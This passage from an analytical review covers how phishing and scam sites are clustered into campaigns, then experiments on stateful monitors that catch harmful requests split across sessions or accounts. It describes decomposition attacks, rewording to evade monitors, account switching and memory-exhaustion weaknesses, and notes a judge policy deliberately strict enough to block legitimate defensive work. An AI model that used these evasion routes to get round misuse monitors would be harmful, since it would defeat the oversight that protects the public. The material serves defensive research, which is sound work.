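The effect of removing this cluster on the detection rates depends on how the researchers averaged them, which neither version makes clear. If they pooled the URLs of all large campaigns and Google had listed almost none from this cluster, removing it would raise the rate for campaigns above 100 URLs from 13% to about 18%. If they weighted every campaign equally, removing one of 1,040 would barely change that rate, though it might change the rate for the smaller group of campaigns above 10,000 URLs.

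The researchers also suggest that attackers behind the large campaigns may use software to generate domain names. An error page shared by thousands of unrelated sites would also produce a cluster with many different domains.

Smaller false merges would be harder to notice. One of the 77,810 campaigns has 1,053 URLs on 782 domains. Google had listed one of those URLs, and the cluster's 596,116 submissions received an average of only 0.03 flags. The 2021 paper treats it as a dangerous campaign whose many submissions made it look safe. But the figures could be the same if hundreds of harmless sites showed the same placeholder page and one malicious site had switched to it. Someone would have to examine the page to tell which explanation is right.

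The paper's main recommendation is that blocklist providers block every URL leading to content known to be malicious. This works well for a fake login page, but for a placeholder page it could block hundreds of harmless sites because one malicious site shows the same page.

### Two campaigns with more in common than a hash

Two of the paper's case studies are more convincing because their URLs have other features in common. One campaign imitated Apple with 4,081 URLs on domains such as "get-apple", "findmy" and "wvvw-icloud". An average of 11 vendors flagged each URL, but Google had listed only two of the URLs. That count may be a poor measure of Google's original performance, since a campaign that so many vendors recognised may have gone offline quickly and then dropped off the list.

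The attackers mostly varied the parts of the address that cost nothing to change. All 4,081 URLs used 12 domains and seven suffixes, which allow at most 84 combinations, so a blocklist with 84 domain entries would have covered the whole campaign.

The other campaign spread malware through 1,589 URLs. Google had again listed two of them, and on average only one vendor flagged each URL. A single domain held 1,175 of the URLs, so listing that domain would have covered 74% of the campaign. The remaining 414 were spread over 260 other domains, and the content hash connected them.

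Most of the campaigns were less concentrated. Almashor and colleagues found an average of about two different domains for every three URLs, so blocking whole domains would usually save much less work. This average gives a two-URL campaign as much weight as one with thousands of URLs, and a two-URL campaign has a domain-to-URL ratio of 100% if its URLs are on different domains.

Identical content also doesn't show that one adversary is behind a cluster, since several gangs can copy or buy the same ready-made phishing page. Almashor and colleagues leave it to future work to trace separate campaigns to a common attacker.

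## Studies that link attacks through shared infrastructure

A content hash can't link sites if the attacker changes the page for each visitor. Some attackers also use cloaking, which Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) describes as showing security scanners a harmless page and victims the malicious one. Defenders can still group such sites by the servers, registrations and reused code behind them.

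Researchers can test the resulting clusters by checking whether the sites are malicious or whether one operator runs them. Security vendors' verdicts help show whether a site is malicious, but not who runs it. Most of the researchers who built these methods checked only whether the sites were malicious.

### What related sites may have in common

| Signal | Why one operator's sites may match | Why unrelated sites may match |
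|---|---|---|
| IP address | One server can host many sites | A hosting company's customers share servers |
| Domain registration | The operator reuses an email address or a registrar (a company that sells domains) | Many people use the same cheap registrar |
| Web-analytics ID | One account counts the visitors to all of the operator's sites | Somebody copies another site's code, including its ID |
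| Page structure | The operator reuses a template | Several people buy or copy the same template |
| Address pattern | One program generates all the URLs | Common web software gives many sites similar addresses |
| Timing | The operator launches many sites at once | Many scammers exploit the same holiday or news event |

An operator can change any of these, but changing all of them for every site takes more work. Most methods therefore combine several signals.

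### One method step by step

Kang and colleagues built EPhishCADE to reduce the number of phishing reports that a security team must investigate separately. They assume that every URL in the input is already known phishing, so the method groups attacks but doesn't detect them. It works as follows:

1. Group pages by how often each type of HTML element, such as an image or a form, appears in their code.
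2. Collect eight signals for each URL: the words in the address, the page's text, the text visible in a screenshot, the IP addresses, two kinds of records that connect names with IP addresses (DNS and reverse DNS), the imitated brand, and the time when somebody first reported the URL.
3. Link every two URLs that share an IP address. Add a point to the link for each signal that matches, and an extra point if the URLs share many IP addresses.
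4. Split the resulting networks into parts, keeping URLs with strong links together.
5. Combine the text of all the pages in each part, and merge parts whose texts are similar even if they share no IP address.

Suppose URLs A and B share one IP address, imitate the same bank and appeared an hour apart, so the link between them has three points. URL C shares only the IP address with A and B, so its link to each has one point, and step 4 would probably separate it from them.

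Step 5 can reunite a campaign that uses several servers, but it can also merge unrelated campaigns. Fake AT&T pages copy AT&T's wording, so two unrelated gangs will produce similar text. In one of the paper's examples, the step merged five groups of pages that all imitated AT&T but had different HTML structures. In another, it merged six groups of banking pages. A shared IP address connected one of the six to three others. Kang and colleagues take this as a possible sign of a common attacker, but they mention no such connection for the remaining two.

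Kang and colleagues tested the method on 3,812 phishing URLs from PhishTank, a public database. They first removed URLs that led to error pages, which was sensible because an error page probably affected Almashor and colleagues' largest cluster. Grouping by HTML structure alone produced 1,050 groups, and the full method reduced this to 891. The researchers count the 15% reduction as a success because analysts have fewer groups to investigate. But a lower count doesn't show that the URLs were grouped correctly, since putting them all in one group would lower it further.

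They also compared the similarity of text within groups to the similarity between groups. In one dataset, the similarity within groups was more than 500 times the similarity between groups for 83.7% of the pairs of groups. A large gap is unsurprising because the method had used the text to form the groups.

It is hard to infer an operator from these signals. In one group from a set of about 20,100 URLs, the reverse DNS records matched on every link, but the imitated brand matched on only 4%. One gang imitating many companies from its own server would produce this pattern, but so would many gangs renting space on the same server. Kang and colleagues didn't compare their groups with known operators.

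### Recognising a campaign's next site

Grouping known attacks saves analysts time, but defenders also want to recognise new sites from the same campaign. Sarker, Melicher and colleagues generated signatures for this purpose in *Automated Generation of Behavioral Signatures for Malicious Web Campaigns* (2024). They loaded about 2.9 million URLs in a modified browser that recorded each page's contents and what its scripts did. This gave them a long list of features for each page, such as a piece of text, the address of a script or a command to the browser.

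The researchers kept features that appeared on more than ten malicious URLs and on no harmless ones. For each of the 50,000 most common features, they collected all the malicious URLs that had it and looked for other features those URLs shared. If there were at least 50 URLs and they shared at least five features, those features became a signature. A new page matches only if it has every feature in the signature.

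This produced 379 signatures, which matched 36,427 malicious URLs with a reported false positive rate of 0.008%, but 28,401 of those URLs came from the data that the researchers had used to create the signatures. False positives were impossible in that data because the researchers had discarded every feature that appeared on a harmless page. The 0.008% rate comes from data they collected later, in which the signatures matched 8,026 malicious URLs and 41 harmless ones.

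Those 8,026 URLs were 10.26% of the malicious URLs in the later data. The signatures made few false matches but missed about nine in ten malicious URLs, and only 192 of the 379 signatures matched anything. Some of the missed URLs may not have belonged to a large campaign, and some campaigns may have ended or changed their code.

The signatures also found 471 suspicious URLs among about 431,000 from real users' traffic. A neural network that looks for malicious scripts had flagged only two of the 471. This suggests that grouping can find attacks that a classifier misses when it judges each item separately, although many of these sites may have contained no malicious script. At least one VirusTotal vendor flagged 286 of the 471. The researchers judged the other 185 malicious by examining the recorded features, including the ones that had triggered the match, so this check was not fully independent.

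None of these checks covers who ran the pages. Two of the ten signatures with the most matches detected fake domain sales, one on 8,017 URLs and the other on 772. They could match pages from two gangs, or two versions of one gang's page.

Defenders can sometimes recognise a campaign from the pattern of its URLs, without loading the pages. Scherz (2025), in *Boosting URL Detection with Syntactic Features in Spam Emails*, studied a spam campaign that used 1.8 million URLs on 286 domains. The method ignores the domain and describes the pattern of the rest of the URL, for example two letters, four letters, and a 36-character string of letters, digits or hyphens, separated by slashes. Defenders can then treat a new domain as suspicious as soon as its URLs match a known malicious pattern.

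Scherz took shapes from one week of email and looked for them in the next week's five million messages. This raised detection by about 5–10%. Scherz describes the false positive rate as comparably low but gives no figure.

The method can make a cluster too broad or too narrow. Many companies put their German home page at an address ending in "/de", so that shape connects unrelated businesses. Random strings of different lengths can also split one campaign into several shapes. When Scherz gave a classifier information about exact shapes, its accuracy fell from 84% to 83%. Accuracy rose to 87% when Scherz merged shapes that differed only in length.

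### Clusters that mix harmful and harmless links

Stivala, Graziano and colleagues (2023), in *From Attachments to SEO*, examined whether the items in a cluster were all malicious. They collected 176,208 PDF files that contained little besides bait, such as a fake "I'm not a robot" box that opened a web page when clicked. They used a neural network and a good deal of manual sorting to group the files into 80 clusters by how the first page looked.

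In 44 clusters, every working link the researchers analysed led to an attack, and the attacks within each cluster were consistent. Nine other clusters contained both harmful and harmless links, so blocking a whole cluster after finding one malicious link would cause false alarms in those nine. The researchers judged eight clusters harmless. Some files in these were about phishing training, which can easily look like phishing.

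The 44 clusters may also contain harmless links that nobody checked. The largest had 78,854 files, and the researchers looked up only 1.28% of them on VirusTotal. They excluded the nine mixed clusters from their later analysis, so their findings about cluster size and duration describe only the clusters that passed the test.

Consistent attacks make a false merge of harmful and harmless files less likely, but they don't reveal how many people made the files.

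In *Characterizing Event-themed Malicious Web Campaigns*, Mia, Pritom and colleagues (2025) also planned to validate clusters by their share of malicious sites. They grouped websites about the war in Ukraine by 34 features of their names, registrations and content, and found that malicious sites often fell into a particular cluster. They take this as a hint that the attackers use common tactics, which is more cautious than concluding that they work together.

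Synthetic data allows a more direct test, because researchers know which campaign each item belongs to. *PhishCluster* (2026) presents a method that summarises a fast stream of URLs into small groups, then combines those groups into campaigns. On a synthetic set of a billion points, it was about ten times as fast as earlier methods and identified campaigns more accurately. But synthetic campaigns behave as their designers expected, and real gangs may share servers and templates in ways that the data leaves out.

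### Hand-made labels and a court case

Some researchers have tried to compare their clusters with known campaigns. In *Understanding Cross-Channel Abuse with SMS-Spam Support Infrastructure Attribution*, Srinivasan, Gupta and colleagues present CHURN, a system that groups the websites advertised in spam text messages. They used 8.32 million complaints from January 2011 to August 2015, which mentioned 17,528 domains. They used an internet provider's records to find which IP addresses each domain had used and how often people looked it up.

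Before grouping anything, the researchers removed 232 IP addresses that hosted enormous numbers of domains and probably served placeholder pages. They also trained a classifier to discard the placeholder pages themselves. CHURN then groups domains in up to three steps:

1. Group domains that have used the same IP addresses, giving less weight to an address the more domains have used it. An address with two domains counts 100 times as much as one with 200.
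2. Divide large clusters by timing, keeping together domains whose daily lookups rise and fall in similar ways.
3. Divide clusters that still contain very different domain names, using the text of their web pages.

The first step alone put almost half of all the domains in one cluster. To measure how much the later steps helped, Srinivasan and colleagues labelled 653 domains by hand and counted how many CHURN placed correctly.

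| Steps used | Domains placed correctly, of 653 |
|---|---|
| IP addresses only | 427 |
| IP addresses and timing | 504 |
| All three steps on every cluster | 609 |
| All three steps, dividing only clusters that seemed to need it | 650 |

IP addresses were clearly not enough, and splitting clusters unnecessarily also caused errors. The result of 650 out of 653 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers assigned the labels by reading the domain names and looking at the web pages, and CHURN uses the same pages in its third step. Comparing its output with these labels therefore mostly tests whether it sorts sites by theme the way a person would.

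The paper's labels put fake Best Buy, Target and Walmart gift-card offers into three campaigns, but Srinivasan and colleagues later describe them as a single campaign with 207 domains. If one operator ran the whole campaign, a system that perfectly matched these theme-based labels would have split that operator's activity into three.

A US Federal Trade Commission case provides some outside evidence about who ran this campaign. The FTC charged people with sending about 42.5 million texts that offered fake gift cards, and the defendants settled in September 2013. Lookups of the campaign's domains had almost stopped by the second half of that year. This suggests that the defendants ran a substantial part of the campaign, but the paper doesn't report which of the 207 domains were theirs. Other scammers may also have stopped when they heard about the charges.

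### Phishing kits and rented servers

A phishing kit is a package of files for setting up a fake website. Its author can sell or give it to many people, whose sites will then share page structure, scripts and address patterns. Some criminals sell phishing as a service, so customers don't have to build the attack themselves.

In *Beyond Isolated Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues seem to have found a cluster of this kind. They analysed 721 phishing emails that had passed the security filters of five organisations between March 2024 and August 2025. They compared every pair of emails on 17 features, including the date, the sender's network, the message and many details of the linked web page. For each pair, they ranked the 17 similarity scores and averaged them, giving the most weight to the five highest. They linked two emails if this average exceeded 0.82 on a scale from 0 to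 1.

An email could join a cluster by resembling just one of its members, so the method could follow attacks that changed gradually. The largest cluster contained 291 emails over 460 days, and the first and last had a similarity of only 0.39. A standard clustering method split the same emails into 32 clusters.

Web-address patterns from threat-intelligence reports identified the phishing service behind 155 of the 291 emails, and it was Tycoon2FA in every case. The cluster therefore probably reflects a product with many customers. The cluster's pages went through nine versions, which hid their code in increasingly elaborate ways. If the service's developers made these changes, all their customers would have received them, so even a shared history of changes doesn't point to a single attacker.

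Boulila and colleagues warn that their clusters don't identify a particular actor, kit or campaign. But elsewhere they infer from the clusters' long lives that the adversaries behind them operated continuously. The clusters may instead have lasted because a service operated continuously while its customers changed.

Using many signals doesn't solve this problem if they all come from the same kit. Experts who worked with the researchers considered five high similarity scores strong evidence that two emails were related. But 14 of the 17 features describe the linked page and what it loads. A shared kit could produce five matches by itself: one in the page's structure, two in its styling and two in its scripts. Those matches would be strong evidence of a shared tool, but little better than a single match as evidence of a shared operator.

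The address patterns also caused false links, matching 36 emails in other clusters whose pages were completely different from Tycoon2FA's. One pattern was so general that it matched Google's Spanish home page.

*A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) describes how researchers started from one known phishing site and found related sites by their appearance and hosting domains. The sites dated back as far as 2020 and targeted 14% of German universities. The researchers refer to one actor, but several people using the same kit and hosting could leave similar traces.

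Rented servers create the same ambiguity. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the largest text-message scams relied on a few IP addresses in "abuse friendly networks". A hosting company that ignores complaints attracts many criminals. Suppose it puts 50 customers on one server and each runs four phishing sites. All 200 sites are malicious, so a blocklist could safely include the whole server. But two sites picked at random have only a 3 in 199 chance, or about 1.5%, of belonging to the same customer. An AI reseller's customers can likewise look like a single user.

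### Following stolen data and money

Where stolen data or money goes is usually better evidence of who runs an attack than the server or web page used. *Phish-Net* (2013) groups phishing sites whose kits send stolen data to the same email address. Someone who receives passwords from two sites benefits from both. But that person may not have set them up, because a kit's author can hide an extra address in the files and receive a copy of everything the kit's customers steal. The paper therefore uses its clusters to look for kit creators as well as active phishers.

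Payments can also show when a method has split one operator into several clusters. *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams* (Phillips and Wilder, 2020) studied 1,560 websites that promised to return more cryptocurrency than a victim sent. Grouping the sites by IP address, registrar, registered owner's details and Google Analytics ID produced 25 clusters with an average of 17 sites each, so most sites belonged to no cluster.

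The researchers then examined the payment addresses on the sites. Every Bitcoin and Ethereum transaction is public, and some transactions show that several addresses probably have the same owner. For example, when one Bitcoin payment draws on two addresses, the same person usually controls both, because spending from an address requires its secret key.

These records connected eight of the 25 clusters to one owner. The eight used different hosting and registration arrangements, so a defender who looked only at infrastructure would have counted eight operations. Phillips and Wilder suspect that a change of registrar or IP addresses often makes an existing operation look like a new one.

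Unrelated scammers can seem to be partners if they collect payments through the same cryptocurrency exchange, because the exchange holds money for many customers and its addresses can appear to belong to one owner. Phillips and Wilder removed addresses that seemed to belong to such services, which made up less than 5% of the total.

The payment records can't prove that the other 17 clusters had different owners. The researchers drew the 1,560 sites from a collection of 7,000 scam sites, and they could extract a Bitcoin address from the landing pages of only 18.1% of that collection and an Ethereum address from 38.7%. An operator could also use a new address for each site and never combine the money in a way that links the sites.

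## Experiments with monitors that remember earlier prompts

A stateful monitor evaluates each request together with earlier ones. The simplest monitors group prompts by account, which requires no clustering. More advanced ones connect prompts from different accounts by their meaning.

### How much a single piece reveals

In 2025, Brown and colleagues measured how well a classifier can recognise a single piece of a harmful request that has been split up. They took questions on dangerous subjects that safety-trained models refuse to answer, along with related questions that the models do answer, and used a small language model to split both into pieces. They labelled a piece harmful if it came from a refused question and harmless otherwise. The harmless pieces also dealt with sensitive subjects, so they were harder to tell apart from the harmful ones than everyday requests about recipes or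 homework would have been.

The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that anyone can download, had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreaks. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the same data, which raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89. This training favoured the defender because the same small model wrote the attacks in both the training data and the test. A real service would have to train on past attackers, and new ones might split their tasks differently.

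A monitor with an AUC of 0.76 may still miss most harmful pieces, because a service can use only thresholds that rarely flag harmless ones. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, this AUC means that harmful pieces score one standard deviation higher on average. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless pieces would then catch only about 9% of harmful ones.

### Keeping an account's most suspicious prompts

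A language model can read only a limited number of prompts at once, so a monitor that reads only each account's latest prompts can miss harmful ones that came before a long run of harmless ones. Brown and colleagues avoid this with a buffer of each user's most suspicious prompts, where a prompt can stay however old it is. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts from most to least suspicious and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses the user's later requests.

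The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts each. The table converts each AUC into the share of harmful items or users that a detector would catch at a 1% false positive rate, again assuming bell curves.

| Detector | AUC | Share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, after training | 0.76 | 9% |
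| The same model with the buffer | 0.79 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 6% |
| The same model with the buffer | 0.86 | 21% |

Without the buffer, the larger model performed worse than the trained classifier, but with the buffer it performed clearly better. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's greater ability to learn from the text it is given. Recognising a plan across 30 prompts is a different skill from scoring one prompt.

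Even the larger gain is modest. If a monitor added up the scores of thirty harmful prompts, each one standard deviation above normal, it would separate attackers from other users almost perfectly, provided the scores were independent. But harmless prompts probably filled much of the buffer, and a classifier tends to make the same mistake on prompts from one source, so their scores are unlikely to be independent.

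Brown and colleagues also measured how many flags were correct when the monitor had to catch 90% of harmful cases. They varied the share of an attacker's prompts that were harmful from one in ten to one in 4,000. Judging prompts separately, precision fell from 15.6% to almost zero. With the buffer, it stayed between 13% and 19%. (The paper also lists an "FPR" for each case, but these figures are all exactly 1 minus the precision. They give the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users flagged.)

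The steady precision may not mean that the monitor worked well. If these users also had at most 400 prompts, then at one harmful prompt in 4,000, fewer than 10% of the "attackers" had sent any harmful prompt. The rest were indistinguishable from harmless users, so the monitor could catch 90% of attackers only by flagging nearly everyone. The 13–19% precision might then be little more than the proportion of attackers in the test. Precision also barely changed when the researchers raised the required recall from 90% to 99%, which fits this explanation.

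The buffer depends on the attacker staying with one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, but argue that each new account may need another payment method or identity check, and that the switching itself may look unusual.

### What a monitor should remember

Language models can now read very long texts, so a service might give a model the whole history instead of a buffer. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared these approaches on attacks spread over many sessions with a company's AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out tasks. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each session separately, the full log, or a buffer of up to 50 top-ranked messages.

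The test included 26 attacks and 28 harmless histories, half of which resembled attacks. In a second version of the test, another model reworded suspicious sessions until the monitor that read each session separately accepted them or the rewording model ran out of attempts.

| What the model read | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on the difficult harmless histories, of 14 |
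|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The buffer | 25 | 19 | 3 |

On the reworded attacks, the model did no better when it read all the sessions together than when it read them one at a time, although the logs fit easily within its context window. In six of those attacks, at least one session still looked harmful by itself, but the model missed it among dozens of routine ones.

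The buffer did best overall, but the reason is uncertain. The original attack histories seem to have had only 22 to 40 messages each, so a buffer for 50 could have held nearly all of them. Merging similar messages and putting the most suspicious first may have helped more than discarding messages. The model also received different instructions when it read the buffer. The test had only 26 attacks, too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences such as 25 against 23.

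The test also gave the monitor sessions that were already grouped. Each history contained the relevant sessions and a few dozen others, whereas an AI company would have to find the relevant ones among millions.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues that a monitor should remember what a user has obtained rather than how suspicious the user seemed. A harmless-looking piece of code may become important only when the same user obtains another piece weeks later. A monitor that scored the first piece and then discarded it could not connect the two.

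Magnet therefore keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that different attacks require, and the monitor uses a row of ones and zeros to record which components each session produced. It combines the rows with a logical OR, so a component stays ticked once any session has produced it. If an attack has four components and two sessions have the rows 1000 and 0010, the user's record is 1010, so two of the four components are ticked. The monitor flags the user when the share of ticked components reaches a chosen threshold.

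Harmless sessions and repeated requests add no ticks, so they can't dilute the record. Isak and Dressman report that a detector that compressed the history into a summary became less accurate when they added either. But because ticks are never removed, the record also penalises long use. A web developer who builds login pages one year and mailing software the next could gradually tick several components of a phishing attack. The checklist also covers only attacks that the experts thought to include.

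Isak and Dressman's own attack tests show why memory across sessions matters. They gave nine models two harmful tasks in 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% when they put all parts of a task in one prompt, 26% when they spread the parts over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used a separate session for each part. But Magnet, like the 2025 buffer, follows a single user ID, and its designers leave attacks spread over several accounts to future work.

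### Clustering conversations across accounts

Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor makes no use of account names when it groups conversations. It compares their embeddings instead. For each new request, it follows these steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation into an embedding.
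3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. If the closest centre is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores the conversation and its score in a buffer, which removes exact duplicates and ranks entries by suspicion.
5. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model acting as a judge reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries, and allows or refuses it. Otherwise the service answers as usual.

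A single request can trigger step 5 if its score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. A cluster can trigger it if the sum of its *k* highest scores passes a threshold and at least *k* earlier conversations each exceed a minimum score.

Suppose *k* is 3, the sum must exceed 1.5, and each score must exceed 0.4. A cluster with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would go to the judge, although no conversation in it is very suspicious alone. A cluster with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 has the same sum but would not go to the judge, because only two of its scores exceed 0.4. The minimum for each score prevents one or two alarming conversations from making a whole cluster look suspicious.

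The instructions tell the judge to treat similar evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session. They also tell it not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or security exercises. But they say the policy is deliberately strict and may block legitimate defensive work.

The method is fast enough for live traffic because it compares requests with cluster centres. If a service had stored a million conversations in 10,000 clusters, each request would need 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Reclustering everything from scratch could require comparing about 500 billion pairs.

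### Results in simulated traffic

To produce attacks, the researchers had a weaker AI model plan how to solve hacking exercises and pass pieces of the work to a stronger model in separate conversations. The weaker model solved none of ten difficult exercises alone and 37–40% with this help, so the pieces were useful to an attacker. The monitor treated the exercises as forbidden, although they are legal and people commonly use them for training.

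The researchers then hid 50 such attacks among public records of AI agents doing programming and web tasks, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless conversations. They compared the stateful monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but judged each conversation on its own. The false positive rate here is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

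| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | False positive rate | Harmless conversations refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 27,200 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 23,500–30,900 |
| 100 | Standard | About 55% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% | 14,700 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 90,100 |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% | 43,000 |

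Grouping raised campaign recall by about 11 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1.47%, which means it caught roughly five more of the 50 attacks. At a recall of 85%, it cut the number of wrongly refused conversations by more than half.

Those error rates are still too high for automatic refusals. One test mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. With a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor refused about 400 harmless conversations, so even if it had refused all 272 harmful ones, about 60% of its refusals would have been mistakes. Real misuse is probably much rarer than in this test, which would make that share even higher.

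Adding harmless traffic also makes the stateful monitor less accurate, because unrelated conversations can enter its clusters. A standard monitor's recall and false positive rate don't depend on other users' activity. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false positive rate of at most 3.09%. With 100, catching 85.0% required a false positive rate of 4.30%. Brown and colleagues say the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and a major AI service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

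The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the researchers' measure of how many turns an attacker completed before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. Some of this improvement comes from higher recall, because the measure counts every turn of a missed campaign. The stateful setting in this comparison caught 85.0% of campaigns, compared with 68.3% for the standard one.

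Campaign recall counts an attack as caught after a single refusal, so the monitor may have interrupted more attacks than it prevented.

Ordinary users would rarely notice a delay. About 99% of requests needed only a score and a search for the nearest cluster, so their response time stayed close to the standard monitor's. Long delays mainly affected the small share of requests that went to the judge.

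### Two repairs after testing

Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

Their work led to two changes. The monitor now matches each request with a set of related clusters instead of a single one, to keep a reworded attack from being split across neighbouring clusters. It also now removes duplicates and shows the judge only the highest-ranked entries, to reduce false alarms from ambiguous conversations that stay in memory.

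The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%, in which testers tried to mislead the judge. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. The paper gives no false positive rate for these tests. The system was still changing during the tests, so the 82% may not apply to the final version.

The monitor was unexpectedly useful against ordinary jailbreaks because testers reused variants of them under new user names. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first, then levelled off.

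This is good evidence that grouping can catch persistent people who repeat themselves, but weaker evidence about a large population of attackers. Six people working on the same exercises probably wrote more similar prompts than six unrelated criminals would.

The experiments also didn't test whether the monitor can distinguish one attacker from several. In the simulated traffic, the researchers planted the attacks among harmless programming and web tasks. Two students practising on the same hacking exercise could end up in one cluster, and the judge, following its instructions, would treat their similar requests as corroboration.

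### Grouping by inferred purpose

Pieces of a split request may have little in common on the surface, which limits any method that groups by ordinary similarity. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained a model to place pieces of the same harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. Their monitor, also called TwinGate, ignores all metadata, on the assumption that an attacker can make every request look as if it came from a different person. (Bowen Sun was also the lead author of *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.)

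TwinGate uses two encoders, which are models that turn text into embeddings. One is an ordinary encoder that represents what a prompt literally says. The researchers trained the other on groups of prompts from known harmful tasks. For a harmful prompt *i* and another piece *p* of the same task, training reduces the quantity

−log( exp(*s*ᵢₚ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / *τ*) ),

where *s* is the similarity between two embeddings, *τ* controls how strongly the closest prompts dominate, and the sum covers every other prompt *j* in the training batch. The quantity falls when *i* moves closer to *p* and further from everything else. The researchers average it over all pieces of the same task.

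The researchers applied this formula only to harmful prompts. Harmless prompts appear in the sum, so training pushes harmful prompts away from them, but it never pulls harmless prompts together. When they treated both kinds alike, performance collapsed. They also included each complete harmful request in the training data. Two pieces of a request with nothing obvious in common could then both move towards the full request, and so towards each other.

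For a new prompt, TwinGate makes at most two checks:

1. If the ordinary encoder finds an earlier prompt with nearly the same meaning, TwinGate repeats its decision on that prompt.
2. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to look for an earlier prompt that seems to serve the same harmful purpose. If one is close enough, TwinGate blocks the new prompt.

The first check stops common harmless questions from triggering alarms through repetition. But it means that one wrongly blocked question can cause later versions of it to be blocked too.

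The second check requires only one matching earlier prompt, which can be one that TwinGate allowed. Because there must be an earlier prompt to match, the first piece of an attack normally gets through. On average, the first block came at position 2.65 in the sequence, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two earlier matches lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

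Because the requirement is low, TwinGate reacts quickly but has very little evidence about who is responsible. If two strangers ask questions that the trained encoder places close together, TwinGate blocks the second person's request. No judge reads the prompts to check whether they form a plan.

### TwinGate's results

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. To produce the harmful ones, three AI models split 8,681 tasks from public safety tests into pieces. The harmless ones came from public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and included 250,625 harmless tasks that the same three models had split. Using the same models for both was sensible, because otherwise the encoder might have learned to recognise a model's writing style instead of harm.

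On tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that read a window of recent requests reached similar recall only with a false positive rate above 10%. Llama Guard 3 had much lower recall at comparable false positive rates.

TwinGate's 0.2% isn't directly comparable with the 1.47% for Brown and colleagues' monitor. TwinGate's rate is the share of harmless requests blocked, while the other is the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would affect about 1.5% of conversations with seven or eight requests. The datasets and attacks also differ, so these results can't show which monitor is better.

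The researchers then let an automated attacker adapt to the defence. The attacker succeeded in about 99% of attempts without TwinGate and 9% with it. Attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded in 18%. The researchers also tried to fill TwinGate's memory with misleading prompts so that it would block ordinary users, but the false positive rate stayed near 0.2%.

TwinGate is fast because it needs no large language model. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. Memory is a tighter constraint, because one processor's memory held about six million past requests and would fill in an hour at that speed. Merging similar entries makes the memory last longer, and detection held up well with one stored entry for every four requests received. A patient attacker could still wait until a busy service had discarded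 the earlier pieces of the attack.

The test may also have been easier than it appears. Most harmful pieces came from tasks about subjects such as weapons or fraud, while the harmless requests came from general collections. An encoder could score well by recognising dangerous subjects without learning to detect the attacker's plan. The paper's example splits an arson request into questions about electrical faults, which electricians and safety inspectors also ask. A convincing test would include many harmless requests from such people.

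### Ordinary users and unused metadata

The harmless traffic in all these experiments was simulated or came from public data. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 study, it consisted largely of benchmark tasks and recordings of AI agents, and included no large group of security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack. TwinGate's test data excluded repeated requests, but in real traffic thousands of people ask the same question, sometimes on the same day because of a news story or a homework deadline.

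Monitors can perform much worse when harmless users want the same help as the attacker. Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the 2026 monitor on such requests, and both blocked almost nothing when held to strict limits on false alarms.

The two cross-account monitors also did not use the signals that researchers use to connect malicious websites. Neither checked whether accounts shared a payment card, an IP address or a registration pattern. Shared details like these could connect two parts of an attack whose text is not similar, and their absence could help separate two students who happen to ask about the same exercise. They could also cause errors, since a VPN can make strangers look connected. AI companies hold these records, but public datasets of prompts rarely include them, so the experiments do not show how much combining metadata with the meaning of prompts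 would improve detection.

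## What AI companies report about linked accounts

Some AI providers publish reports on misuse they have shut down. Anthropic's reports describe several operations in which it linked many accounts or sessions, sometimes using payment and network records that the experiments lacked.

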